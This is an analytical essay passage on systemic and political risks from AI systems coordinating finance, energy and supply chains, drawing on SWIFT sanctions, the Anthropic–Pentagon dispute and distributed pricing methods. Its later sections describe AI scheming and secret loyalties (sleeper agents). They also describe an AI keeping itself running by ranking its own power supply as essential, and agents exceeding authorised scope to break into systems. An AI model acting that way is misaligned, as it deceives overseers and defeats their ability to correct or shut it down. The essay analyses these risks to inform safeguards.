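An insurer can cover thousands of houses because they rarely burn down together. Similarly, a large group of independent agents has fairly predictable losses because the agents rarely suffer large losses at the same time. Nagaraj and Lee split each agent's loss into an individual part, which averages out across the group, and a part caused by a shared fault, which doesn't.

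A simple case uses parameters from one of their illustrations, rescaled to make the numbers easier to read. Individual losses average 15 per agent. The shared fault has a 3 per cent chance of occurring and costs every agent a further 100. The expected loss is therefore 15 + 3 = 18. To judge how bad things can get, Nagaraj and Lee use expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, here the worst 5 per cent. With a very large group, the shared fault accounts for three-fifths of those cases, so the expected shortfall is

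15 + (3/5) × 100 = 75.

The result does not depend on the number of agents. Adding another thousand agents that use the same model leaves the figure at 75, whereas it would settle at 15 if there were no shared fault.

A separate simulation of customer-service agents estimates how much money a firm would have to set aside per agent to cover recoverable losses 99 per cent of the time. The amount is $2,245 for a single agent, $153 each for 256 independent agents, and $782 each, about five times as much, for 256 agents that share a model. Pooling agents that share a model still saves about 70 per cent as much as pooling independent ones, but adding more of them would barely reduce the amount per agent further.

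All these numbers are illustrative, because Nagaraj and Lee chose the parameters to show the pattern and did not estimate them from real markets or deployments. They call that estimation the central open problem. The mathematics shows that a shared fault sets a minimum level of risk, but it can't show whether that minimum is high enough to matter for any actual bank or grid.

The minimum risk could rise as more firms join. An attacker who breaks into a shared supplier can harm all its customers, so a larger customer base makes the supplier a more tempting target. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, an attacker after money switches to attacking the shared supplier once 36 agents depend on it, while an attacker who mainly wants disruption switches at five. If they are right, past incidents are a poor guide to this risk, because most of them come from criminals who had little reason to attack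 the supplier.

This part of the argument assumes that attacking the supplier takes the same resources however many customers it has. A supplier with thousands of customers can usually afford better security than any of them could alone, which would make it harder to attack. Nagaraj and Lee's model allows for stronger defences but does not link their strength to the supplier's size.

Using AI to watch for faults helps less than it seems if the monitors also share a model, because they will tend to have the same blind spot. In the paper's formula, if half of the error in each monitor's readings is common to all of them, averaging the readings from 100 monitors removes only about half of the error of a single one.

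Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove the shared risk of irreversible harm and that only prevention can, for example by limiting how many firms depend on one model. This conclusion depends partly on how they classify the remedies. They assume that detection comes too late to stop an irreversible action, and they count a check that holds a large payment before it settles as prevention, though a bank manager might call it monitoring. Their advice is still useful, because a check made before an irreversible action can prevent harm that a later alarm cannot.

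### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fought openly over who sets the terms for using them. Anthropic had supplied classified US government networks since June 2024. TechInformed reports that, according to Anthropic, the Pentagon said it would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, quotes the company's explanation that current models are too unreliable for such weapons and that such surveillance violates fundamental rights.

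On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk. A week later the Pentagon said the designation was "effective immediately", a move Fortune (2026) called unprecedented. The designation allowed the government to bar its contractors from using Claude as well.

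Hegseth and Anthropic disagreed about how far the ban reached. Hegseth had implied that anyone doing business with the military would have to stop doing business with Anthropic. Anthropic said he had no legal authority to require this. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

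The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the courts reached different conclusions about them. In August a federal judge in California found the designation under one law to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

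Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court asked only whether the Pentagon's decision was reasonable. The government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and a statement by Anthropic that its terms of use ruled out a possible military operation. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority accepted this concern and did not require proof of hostile intent.

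The court also considered what a supplier could do to its own product. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, which is true of almost any company that trains and updates its own model. But the court gave the government the benefit of the doubt on national security, so its ruling is weak evidence of what Anthropic could have done in practice.

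Seventeen former national security officials asked the court to reconsider. They argued that companies will avoid setting safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On 18 November the government urged the full court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The matter was still undecided two days later, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant a rehearing.

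The dispute is a useful test of a supplier's power because both sides carried out their threats. Anthropic kept its restrictions, but it could not make the Pentagon accept them, because the Pentagon had other suppliers. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May, xAI, Google and six other technology companies had agreed to provide AI for classified systems. Anthropic kept its other customers but claims to have lost billions of dollars in business. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* notes that no court has confirmed this estimate.

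Contractors that had built Claude into their products had less choice than either side. They could lose the model even if it worked well and they accepted its terms. Cecchetti and colleagues had warned in 2025 that legal decisions could make an AI provider unusable, though their examples were copyright, private data and unethical behaviour by the AI.

A government can also affect operators abroad by restricting what their supplier can provide. Harris and Cho note that the US Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June. A foreign grid operator or bank that relied on a model under such controls could lose access to it for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. The supplier's government might then have more control over the operator than the supplier does.

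### When leverage becomes control

A supplier's leverage depends on how long its customers can manage without it. If a bank could check payments by hand for only two days but needed six months to move to another model, a threat to cut off the service would be an emergency. A grid operator that could schedule its power stations without the model for a year would have time to replace it. Fallback operation therefore protects customers against the supplier's demands as well as its breakdowns.

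Cecchetti and colleagues note that firms can face significant costs when they leave a provider, even one that is in financial trouble or has been hit by ransomware. Britain's grid operator, NESO, gave a similar reason for staying with Palantir.

A supplier that cut off essential customers would itself lose income and probably face lawsuits, so a threat to do so over a minor disagreement would not be very believable. Smaller changes are easier to make, such as raising prices, retiring an old model or rewriting the terms of use.

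A supplier comes closest to having decision authority when it updates its model. Suppose a grid company uses a supplier's AI model to choose which districts to disconnect in a shortage, and an update makes the model give more weight to lost business income. In the next shortage, factories stay on and homes lose power. Nobody at the grid company chose this, and the supplier may not have intended it. The grid company still makes the decision if it can test each update and keep the old version. But if updates install automatically and the company can't tell what has changed, the supplier has in effect made the decision.

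CrowdStrike was in a similar technical position in July 2024. It sent an update straight to customers' machines, and customers could not delay that type of update. The harm was accidental, but an attacker inside the company, or a government able to give it orders, could have used the same route to cause harm deliberately.

It seems reasonable to call a supplier a single point of control if it can withhold or reshape a vital service in several sectors, the operators cannot refuse or replace it in time, and no court or regulator can step in before harm occurs. Anthropic did not meet these conditions in its dispute with the Pentagon. A less prominent supplier could meet them more easily if hundreds of operators had built its software into their daily work and none had tried running without it.

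### Rival models and open weights

Competition reduces a supplier's leverage by letting customers switch to another supplier. Open-weight models also reduce it. Anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and run a copy of the model on their own computers. The developer can't switch off or alter that copy.

| Problem | Operators use rival models | Each operator runs the same open model |
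|---|---|---|
| Outages | Less likely to affect everyone, unless the models share a cloud | Less likely to affect everyone, unless the copies share a cloud |
| Shared mistakes | Less likely, but possible if the models learned from similar data | Just as likely |
| Changes or withdrawal by the supplier | Affect fewer operators | Cannot affect existing copies |

Operators that use different brands of AI may be less independent than they appear. Suppose the bank and the grid operator use one model and the logistics firm uses another, each with an independent 0.5 per cent chance of failing in a year. The chance that both models fail is one in 40,000, compared with one in 200 if all three operators share a model. But if both models run in the same cloud, and the cloud has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing that year, the chance that all three operators lose their AI is about one in 1,000. Nearly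 all of that risk comes from the cloud, so adding a third model would barely reduce it.

Dividing a network into isolated parts has a similar weakness. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, a compromised agent can infect others, and a successful outbreak reaches about 80 per cent of the agents. Splitting them into 16 isolated groups limits an outbreak to 5 per cent if the attacker enters only one group, but an attacker who can enter all 16 still reaches 80 per cent. Nagaraj and Lee consider isolated groups that all use the same login system "close to no segmentation at all".

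Different models can also move together because they respond to one another. Suppose, using invented figures in Nagaraj and Lee's equation, that trading agents from rival suppliers each start with a loss of 15, and each agent's loss then grows by a share of the others' average loss. If that share is 20 per cent in calm markets, the average loss settles at 15/(1 − 0.2), or about 19. If agents copy each other more in a panic and the share rises to 80 per cent, the average settles at 15/(1 − 0.8) = 75. Buying from several suppliers would not solve this problem, because the agents' losses rise together even though they share no model.

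Open weights give an operator the most protection against a supplier that changes its terms, if the operator has the computers and staff to run the model. The operator also has to find and repair faults itself or pay someone else to. If most operators hired the same company to host and maintain their copies, they would again depend on a single critical supplier.

Cecchetti and colleagues add that decentralised models could escape oversight and create unpredictable exposures. A regulator that finds a flaw in a commercial model can ask the supplier which operators use it. But if hundreds of operators have each downloaded and modified an open model, the regulator may not know which versions still have the flaw.

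## How control over several sectors could become political power

A party that can withhold electricity, payments and deliveries has obvious economic leverage over the people who need them. The leverage becomes political when the party uses it to get its way on matters unrelated to stability, such as who may publish, protest or stand for office. The argument that a cross-sector coordinator could give someone this power has four premises:

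1. The coordinator becomes indispensable, so nobody can switch it off without serious harm.
2. Whoever holds it can withhold power, payments or goods from chosen people or organisations.
3. The people and institutions that could object depend on it too.
4. The holder no longer needs the workers, officials and soldiers whose refusal used to limit rulers.

There is some evidence for each premise, but most of it comes from work on banks, armies and whole economies, so applying it to a coordinator takes some inference. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step in such a chain does not support the other steps. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of coming true given the ones before it, the chance of all four coming true would be 41 per cent; at 50 per cent each, it would be 6 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures. But even without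 the fourth premise, the first three would allow serious coercion, and the fourth would make it much harder to reverse.

### Becoming indispensable

A system can become indispensable without anyone planning it. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how the world came to depend on SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to send each other payment instructions. In the 1970s, banks arranged foreign payments over public telegram and telex lines, which were slow and insecure. First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, built its own system and hoped to sell it to other banks. Its rivals worried about depending on a competitor, so a group of European and American banks set up SWIFT as a cooperative.

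About 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT in 1977. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. Each new member made the network more useful to the others, so leaving became less attractive. In 1997 the European Commission acted against SWIFT's monopoly by making it open its network to institutions it had turned away, but as a result more institutions came to rely on it.

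Political scientists Farrell and Newman find the same pattern in other economic networks. Newcomers tend to connect to the hub that already has the most connections, and a challenger has to persuade many users to move at once. A coordinator could plausibly grow the same way, because its forecasts for a port would improve if the port's bank and power company also shared their data. This is an inference, since Farrell and Newman studied financial messaging and the internet and mention supply chains only in passing.

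According to Farrell and Newman, the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected these networks to develop several hubs and the gaps between well-connected and poorly connected countries to shrink. SWIFT is good evidence against this view for payments. But Farrell and Newman claim only that hubs resist change in the short to medium term, and they exclude commodity markets that have many suppliers and need no shared infrastructure. A grain buyer can usually buy from another dealer, so it would be harder for a coordinator to become indispensable in grain than in payments.

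The first premise can also fail if organisations refuse to join, as the Soviet ministries did with OGAS. If every sector keeps a working fallback, switching the coordinator off would cost money but not cause a disaster.

### Withholding things selectively

According to Farrell and Newman, a hub gives power to a state with authority over it in two ways. The first is the panopticon effect, the ability to see what passes through the hub. It is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer can watch everybody. The second is the chokepoint effect, the ability to cut others off.

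The United States used SWIFT in both ways. In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked for access to SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone operator, and resisted similar pressure for most of the decade. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas for the data, which SWIFT found hard to resist because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. The Treasury then secretly used the records for years to trace terrorist funding.

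The best-known use of SWIFT as a chokepoint came in 2012. In February, a US Senate committee backed a measure that would have let the government punish SWIFT for serving the 19 Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions that used its network. In March, the European Union (EU) prohibited messaging services from dealing with the banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them, including Iran's central bank. Three years later, Iran's foreign minister made the lifting of sanctions a condition of any nuclear deal, and ending the SWIFT ban became a key part of the agreement. The EU also stopped importing Iranian oil in 2012, so it is hard to say how much of the pressure came from the SWIFT ban alone.

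Farrell and Newman stress that to gain power from a hub, a state needs legal or physical authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let the state use that authority. The United States also had many of the internet's hubs, but it rarely used them to cut others off. It had committed to keeping online business largely free of government control, had few legal tools to force technology companies to help, and thought an open internet served its interests. The second premise can therefore fail even when the technology works perfectly.

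States have used SWIFT against foreign banks, but Canada offers a closer example of what a ruler could do to citizens at home. In February 2022 its government declared an emergency over protests that had blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings, and it let banks freeze protesters' accounts without a court order. The banks froze more than 200. A democratic government was thus able to cut selected people off from their money within days, and Canada's Federal Court did not rule the declaration unreasonable until January 2024.

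Electricity has been harder to withhold from one person, since shutting off a circuit cuts power to everyone on it. With smart meters, a utility can disconnect a single address remotely. A coordinator with access to meters, bank accounts and delivery orders could in principle target a single household or firm in all three sectors.

Such targeting would also be easier to hide in a system that rations things for good reasons. People will ask who did it if a newspaper loses power on a calm spring day. But during a shortage that also cuts off 200 other businesses, whoever controls the system can say that the software ranked the newspaper as less essential. To prove otherwise, the newspaper would need to see how the system ranked everybody else.

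### What three sectors add to one

People who lose one service usually look for a substitute, and they generally find it through another service. A business without electricity buys diesel for a generator, and one whose bank has frozen its account asks its suppliers for credit. Farrell and Newman similarly argue that the sanctions on Iran would have been far less effective if the United States and the EU could have closed only their own markets, because Iran could have turned to other financial partners.

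Suppose a printing firm publishes material that the holder of this control dislikes. The firm has a generator, enough diesel for three days, enough money to buy diesel for another 90 days, and enough paper for 20 days. These figures are invented, but they show how much the firm's survival depends on the sectors the holder leaves alone.

| What the holder withholds | How the printer copes | How long it can print |
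|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Uses its stored diesel, then buys more | 93 days |
| Payments | Buys on credit from suppliers who trust it | 30 days |
| Deliveries | Uses its paper, then collects more in its own van at extra cost | 60 days |
| All three | Uses its stored diesel | 3 days |

The printer lasts at least a month under any one of these measures, but only three days under all of them together. With its bank account frozen, it can't buy diesel, and nobody would deliver it anyway. If three separate companies controlled the three sectors, they would all have to agree to act against the printer to have the same effect.

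If one fuel dealer outside the system accepted cash, and the printer had enough cash in its safe, the printer could keep printing for 20 days, until its paper ran out. The holder's power over the printer would therefore depend heavily on whether that dealer stayed in business, even if the dealer sold only a tiny share of the country's diesel.

Combining the sectors would also strengthen the panopticon effect. Payment records might show who donates to a group, electricity use might show when its office is occupied, and deliveries might show what it is printing. Whoever controlled all three sectors could use these records to work out which item the group can't replace, and withhold only that.

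Precise targeting would make threats more believable. Nye has argued that countries with closely connected economies hesitate to attack each other because they would damage themselves. A supplier that threatens to cut off every bank faces the same problem. But cutting off one printing company would hardly affect the rest of the economy, so whoever controls the coordinator would lose little by carrying out the threat.

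### When those who could object depend on the system

The third premise is that those who could in theory stop the holder also depend on the system. Regulators, judges, legislators, journalists and rival companies all need electricity, money and goods, and so do the people they represent. A regulator might hesitate to suspend the coordinator if that could stop wages and heating for millions of people. Danielsson and Uthemann's worry that officials may become unable to switch off a financial AI applies even more strongly to a system that covers three sectors.

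Dependence can also come from a shared benefit. When the US Treasury's use of SWIFT data became known, some European politicians protested on civil liberties grounds. But Farrell and Newman conclude that the dominant coalition in EU politics quietly approved, provided the United States shared what it learned. Similarly, a government that relied on a coordinator's forecasts might be reluctant to ask how else the coordinator's owner used the data.

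By 2018 the United States had withdrawn from the Iran nuclear deal and threatened new restrictions, which the EU opposed. SWIFT is based in Belgium, but it still cut off key Iranian institutions, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system. Some European politicians, including Germany's foreign minister, then began discussing a separate payment channel. Farrell and Newman were unsure whether the EU could build one. The episode is fairly good evidence that dependence can weaken even a very powerful objector.

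The first company or citizen to object also takes the greatest risk. Suppose that 100 firms rely on the coordinator and that whoever controls it can punish five at a time without disrupting the economy. A firm that objects alone is certain to be punished, but if all 100 object together, each has a 5 per cent chance of punishment. Each firm therefore has a reason to wait for the others, and a controller who sees their payments and orders might identify the early objectors before the other firms hear of them.

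Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is evidence against this premise. The company could afford to refuse the government's terms partly because it had many other customers. The premise is therefore weakest where objectors have independent income and supplies. Even a firm that depends on the coordinator might object early, while the coordinator is still easy to replace.

### When rulers no longer need people's cooperation

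Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers to carry out their orders, which spreads power through society. Chile's truck owners used this power when they went on strike in 1972. A coordinating system, Cybersyn's telex network, helped the government get round the strike, but the government still needed drivers who were willing to work.

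Forethought, a research organisation, argues that advanced AI could remove this limit, and describes three risk factors for a coup. The first is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. In one of its scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers during a period of tension with a rival power. The manufacturer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, so the robots will carry out some illegal orders. A coordinator could have the same flaw if its designers told it to follow both the rationing rules and the energy minister without saying which takes priority.

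The second risk factor is secret loyalty, in which an AI system might appear to serve the public while covertly working for someone else. The head of an AI company could order its AI staff to build this loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to their successors. Researchers have already made "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. A coordinator with a secret loyalty could work properly for years and then favour one party's supporters in a severe shortage. Ordinary monitoring would probably miss the loyalty, because severe shortages are rare.

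The third is exclusive access to AI that is better than any human expert at strategy, persuasion, weapons design or cyberattack. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or even billions of copies of such a system, if each were as efficient as a human brain. A few people could then have more skilled labour than any government has today. If they also controlled a coordinator, they could use that labour to study its data and choose whom to pressure.

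Forethought's scenarios are set in armies, governments and AI companies, so applying its three risk factors to a coordinator is an inference. All three also require AI much more capable than anything available when Forethought was writing in April 2025, and the first two require important institutions to adopt it. Forethought notes that many researchers and industry leaders consider such AI plausible within five or ten years.

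Physical work is another obstacle, because a ruler would need electricians to repair power lines and drivers to deliver fuel until robots could replace them. Even the CrowdStrike outage, which was caused by a software fault, needed repairs by hand. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but it concedes that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

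People could also lose influence without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence their governments and economies partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems need them. A state that depends on its citizens' labour, taxes and military service has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If AI does most of the work and generates most of the tax revenue, that reason weakens, even if no one intends it. Kulveit and colleagues expect such changes to spread, because those who gain economically can also influence politics and culture.

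They mention infrastructure and supply chains only briefly, but a coordinator could contribute too. If its objective were to protect economic output, then in a shortage it would keep data centres and automated factories running and cut off homes, because homes produce little that it measures. Elected officials could change the objective, but they might decide not to if the data centres paid most of the country's taxes.

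*Gradual Disempowerment* has had less scrutiny than the work on sanctions, and the scenario it describes has not occurred. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, notes that such accounts all assume uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stalls while societies still need many human workers, the fourth premise fails, and strikes and refusals keep much of their force. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument that AI makes local knowledge transferable supports the premise, because an operator whose knowledge the centre has copied is easier to replace.

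### A government, a company or the AI as holder

Of the actors that might misuse a coordinator, a government would need the fewest new powers. It already has police, courts and the authority to make laws, and emergency legislation often allows it to ration essential goods. It usually lacks detailed knowledge of who depends on what, which a coordinator would supply. Elections, judges, regional governments and the laws that created the coordinator are obstacles to such misuse, though a government with a large majority can often change those laws.

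Some experts think a government with sufficiently advanced AI would hardly need infrastructure to dominate other countries. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this the dominance doctrine in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Its supporters expect that whichever country first develops superintelligent AI will use it for research and weapons, and so gain an overwhelming advantage over all its rivals. Amadori and colleagues add that it's unclear whether such a country would remain stable at home. An AI that coordinates finance, energy and supply chains would probably matter more for controlling a country's own population than for defeating a foreign army.

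A company that supplies the system starts with technical control that a government lacks, because it trains the system, sends the updates and may be the only party that fully understands the data. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warns that if an AI company's internal systems speed up its own research, it could pull far ahead and accumulate power that outsiders don't detect, which could eventually disrupt democratic institutions. The paper doesn't apply this to infrastructure, but a supplier could, for example, have a much stronger model internally than the one regulators had tested, and use it to analyse the coordinator's data.

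A company can't arrest anyone, and a government can ban or prosecute it. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows how quickly a government can turn on a supplier. A company that openly cut off electricity to its critics would give the state a reason to take over its system. The company would be safer making small changes that favour its friends, or sharing the benefits with officials. An alliance of officials and executives would have both legal authority and technical control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists human takeover by "whoever controls superintelligence" as a separate danger from takeover by AI.

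The AI could also hold decision authority itself. In the most worrying case, it pursues goals that its developers did not intend and hides this from them, which Stix and colleagues call scheming. More resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, so an AI might try to secure them even if ruling is not one of its goals. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that a capable AI will not necessarily seek power. In July 2026, OpenAI agents acted outside their authorised scope during a cybersecurity test and broke into another company's systems. This shows that AI agents can exceed their limits without being told to, but it is weak evidence that an AI would seek political power.

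Authority could also pass to an AI without any scheming, if officials approved all its plans and eventually lost the ability to make their own. No person would then be using the AI to rule, and voters could not change policy by replacing officials, because the new officials would also be unable to deliver a different one.

Unlike a government, an AI stops working without electricity, computers and people to maintain them, so its operators could ordinarily turn it off. However, an AI that coordinates energy would help decide which data centres get electricity, including the ones it runs on. If it tried to stay in operation, it might not need to resist its operators openly, because it could rank its own power supply as essential and present this as good engineering.

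The most extreme outcome is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain. A singleton can be good or bad, and could be a world democracy, a dictator or an AI.

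An AI that coordinated one country's finance, energy and supply chains would fall well short of making its holder a singleton. It might give the holder a good deal of control over the national economy, but it could not stop a foreign army and probably could not stop a mutiny at home. The holder would also need similar power in every other major country, or a way to defeat them.

### Why concentrated control may not end in catastrophe

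Societies already live with some concentrated power. A central bank can change borrowing costs across a country in an afternoon, and a grid operator can order blackouts. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing over decisions doesn't by itself disempower people, because they may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. In their account, a loss of influence becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to recover it. They also distinguish this permanent loss from human extinction and from an irreversible collapse of civilisation, which need separate arguments.

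By this standard, an owner who used a coordinator to silence a newspaper would do serious harm but would not disempower humanity, or even one country. Voters might elect a new government, which could break up the company. The objection is a good reply to the claim that integration leads straight to catastrophe. But it is less reassuring about lesser harms, since a year of selective blackouts could decide an election even if a court later punished those responsible.

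The people who operate physical infrastructure are another check. On a grid like the one in Texas, an order to disconnect one newspaper would have to pass through utility staff, who could refuse it, leak it or ask for it in writing. This protection works only if a person has to carry out the order and understands it well enough to object. A coordinator might remove either condition. For example, an engineer who receives a list of 10,000 addresses to disconnect may not notice that one belongs to a newspaper.

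Courts can stop a holder too, but they are slow. Anthropic waited months for a ruling in its favour, and the Canadian protesters waited much longer. The printer in the example would have had to close after three days. Courts would protect people better if a judge could restore the printer's services during the case, and if someone other than the holder could carry out the judge's order.

Perhaps the most important objection is that weak coordination can also be politically dangerous. People who lose heating, wages and food at the same time may welcome anyone who promises to restore them, including someone who intends to rule without limits. Chile's armed forces seized power eleven months after the truck owners' strike, amid severe inflation and shortages. The coup had many other causes, but a government able to keep supplies moving and prices stable would have given its opponents fewer opportunities.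 A well-run coordinator might therefore protect a democracy by preventing emergencies that lead people to accept extreme measures.

Fast emergencies could be especially dangerous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes Robert Kennedy, a negotiator in the Cuban missile crisis, who believed that the Americans would have chosen a far riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours. If several sectors began to fail within minutes, officials might grant broad powers to whoever appeared able to act, without having time to set conditions.

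This is a good argument for coordinating well and agreeing on the conditions before a crisis, but a weaker one for giving a single holder control. Emergencies also remove the restraints on existing systems. SWIFT protected its records from governments for most of the 1990s, then let the US Treasury search them after one terrorist attack. Emergency powers don't always end with the emergency. Canada withdrew its emergency measures after nine days, but the Treasury's search programme was still running in 2017, when the European Commission endorsed it as an important tool against terrorism.

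## Technical safeguards: coordination without central command

Separate sectors can get most of the benefit of a joint decision without giving anyone the power to command them all. In the earlier example, data centres, cold stores and other industry must together cut their electricity use by 300 MW. A planner who knew all their losses would assign them cuts of about 43, 86 and 171 MW respectively. A grid operator can reach the same plan without asking them to report their losses, by offering every group €343 per megawatt and letting each choose how much to cut. When the data centres have cut *a* megawatts, the next one costs them 8*a* euros, so they stop at about 43 MW, where that cost reaches €343. For the same reason, the cold stores stop at about 86 MW and other industry at about 171 MW.

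### Finding the price

The operator can find the right price by trial and error. It announces a price, adds up the cuts that the groups offer, and raises the price until the total is large enough. In the table, it starts at €200 and adds €0.80 for every megawatt still missing. Nobody switches anything off until the search is over.

| Round | Price per MW | Data centres (MW) | Cold stores (MW) | Other industry (MW) | Still missing (MW) |
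|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €200 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 125 |
| 2 | €300 | 38 | 75 | 150 | 38 |
| 3 | €330 | 41 | 83 | 165 | 11 |
| 4 | €339 | 42 | 85 | 170 | 3 |
| 5 | €342 | 43 | 85 | 171 | 1 |

Mathematicians call the final price a Lagrange multiplier. It equals the extra loss to the three groups combined if the target rose by one megawatt. *Sharing Energy in Wide Area* (2024), which designs a trading scheme for customers who both use and produce electricity, proves that adjusting prices this way leads to the best plan for the problem it studies.

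The search can fail if the steps are too large. If the operator added €2.50 for every missing megawatt, the price would jump from €200 to €512, fall to €141 and then swing more and more widely. *Distributed Model Predictive Consensus via the Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers* (2012) warns that the basic method is guaranteed to settle only if the steps are suitable and some rather strong assumptions hold. One of these is that losses rise smoothly. If a smelter can give up either 200 MW or nothing, no price will make it give up the 100 MW the grid needs from it.

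Paying €343 for each of the 300 MW would cost the operator about €103,000. Alternatively, the groups could start from equal cuts of 100 MW and pay one another €343 for each megawatt traded. The data centres would pay about €19,600 and the cold stores €4,900 to cut less, and other industry would receive the full €24,500 for cutting more. Compared with equal cuts, this leaves the data centres €13,100 better off, other industry €5,100 and the cold stores €400. Other industry therefore no longer has a reason to refuse its 171 MW cut.

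Using a price also handles the case of the glassworks that misled the planner. If the furnace is at a delicate stage, other industry offers smaller cuts, the price rises to €600, and the groups arrive at the plan a fully informed planner would have chosen. This is close to what Hayek had in mind, but it works only if someone at the glassworks, or its software, takes the furnace into account when answering.

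Prices measure what people can pay, which may differ greatly from what they need. A household with a sick child and little money might accept €343 to go without heating. Someone would have to exempt such households or give them a protected minimum before the bidding began.

### Splitting the problem between its owners

A related method, the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), makes the search steadier. It splits one large optimisation among several parties, each of which keeps its own data and solves its own part. ADMM dates from the 1970s, and the survey *Distributed Optimization and Statistical Learning via the Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers* (Boyd, Parikh and colleagues, 2011) helped popularise it.

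In the 300 MW example, the operator would send each group a price and a suggested cut. The suggestion is the group's last offer plus a third of whatever is still missing. The group then picks the cut *x* that minimises

loss − price × *x* + (*ρ*/2)(*x* − suggested cut)².

The last term penalizes moving far from the suggestion, and the number *ρ* sets how heavily. After each round, the operator raises the price if the offers still fall short. Once the offers add up to 300 MW and stop changing, each one equals its suggestion, so the penalty disappears and the groups have the same plan as before. When losses don't rise smoothly, ADMM is only a heuristic, as *Decomposable Formulation of Transmission Constraints for Decentralized Power Systems Optimization* (2020) acknowledges.

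In *Formulation and Experimental Validation of Price-Based Control of Flexible Prosumers*, Grammatikos, Ali and Sossan (2025) tested ADMM on a small laboratory grid in Switzerland. Five simulated customers each had a battery, solar panels and ordinary demand based on measurements from office buildings. To keep the voltage within limits, the operator sent each customer a price formula, received a planned level of consumption in return, checked the effect on the network and adjusted the formula.

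Without coordination, every battery charged early, when electricity was cheap, and had no room left for the midday solar power, so the voltage rose too high. With coordination, the batteries sold energy early and absorbed solar power at midday, when the operator's price turned negative to encourage consumption, and the voltage stayed within its limits. An ordinary tariff can therefore cause voltage problems by itself, because batteries facing the same price at the same moment all respond in the same way.

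The search took about 80 rounds to settle and had a time limit of 60 seconds. That is fast enough for a plan revised every ten minutes, but far too slow to replace the governors and relays that respond to a falling frequency within seconds. In a simulated day, coordination reduced the five customers' combined earnings by 1.13 Swiss francs, and the customer at the far end of the line lost 0.92 of that. Grammatikos and colleagues suggest that the operator could compensate customers for such losses.

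This is good evidence that the method can work on a small electricity network, but nobody appears to have tried it across finance, energy and supply chains. Covering all three would require separate prices for power, fuel, transport and perhaps credit, and each price would affect the others. Privacy would also be weaker than it looks, because the data centres offer 25 MW at €200 and 37.5 MW at €300, and anyone who sees a few such answers can work out how their losses rise.

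### The cost of a local veto

This scheme easily accommodates a local veto. If the data centres refuse to cut more than 30 MW, the price rises to €360, the cold stores cut 90 MW and other industry cuts 180 MW. The total loss rises by 1.5 per cent, to €52,200. The increase is small because the best plan equalises the cost of the last megawatt cut in every group, so moving a few megawatts between groups has little effect on the total.

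| Veto | Cuts: data centres, cold stores, other industry (MW) | Total loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43, 86, 171 | €51,400 | – |
| Data centres refuse more than 30 MW | 30, 90, 180 | €52,200 | 1.5% |
| Data centres refuse any cut | 0, 100, 200 | €60,000 | 17% |
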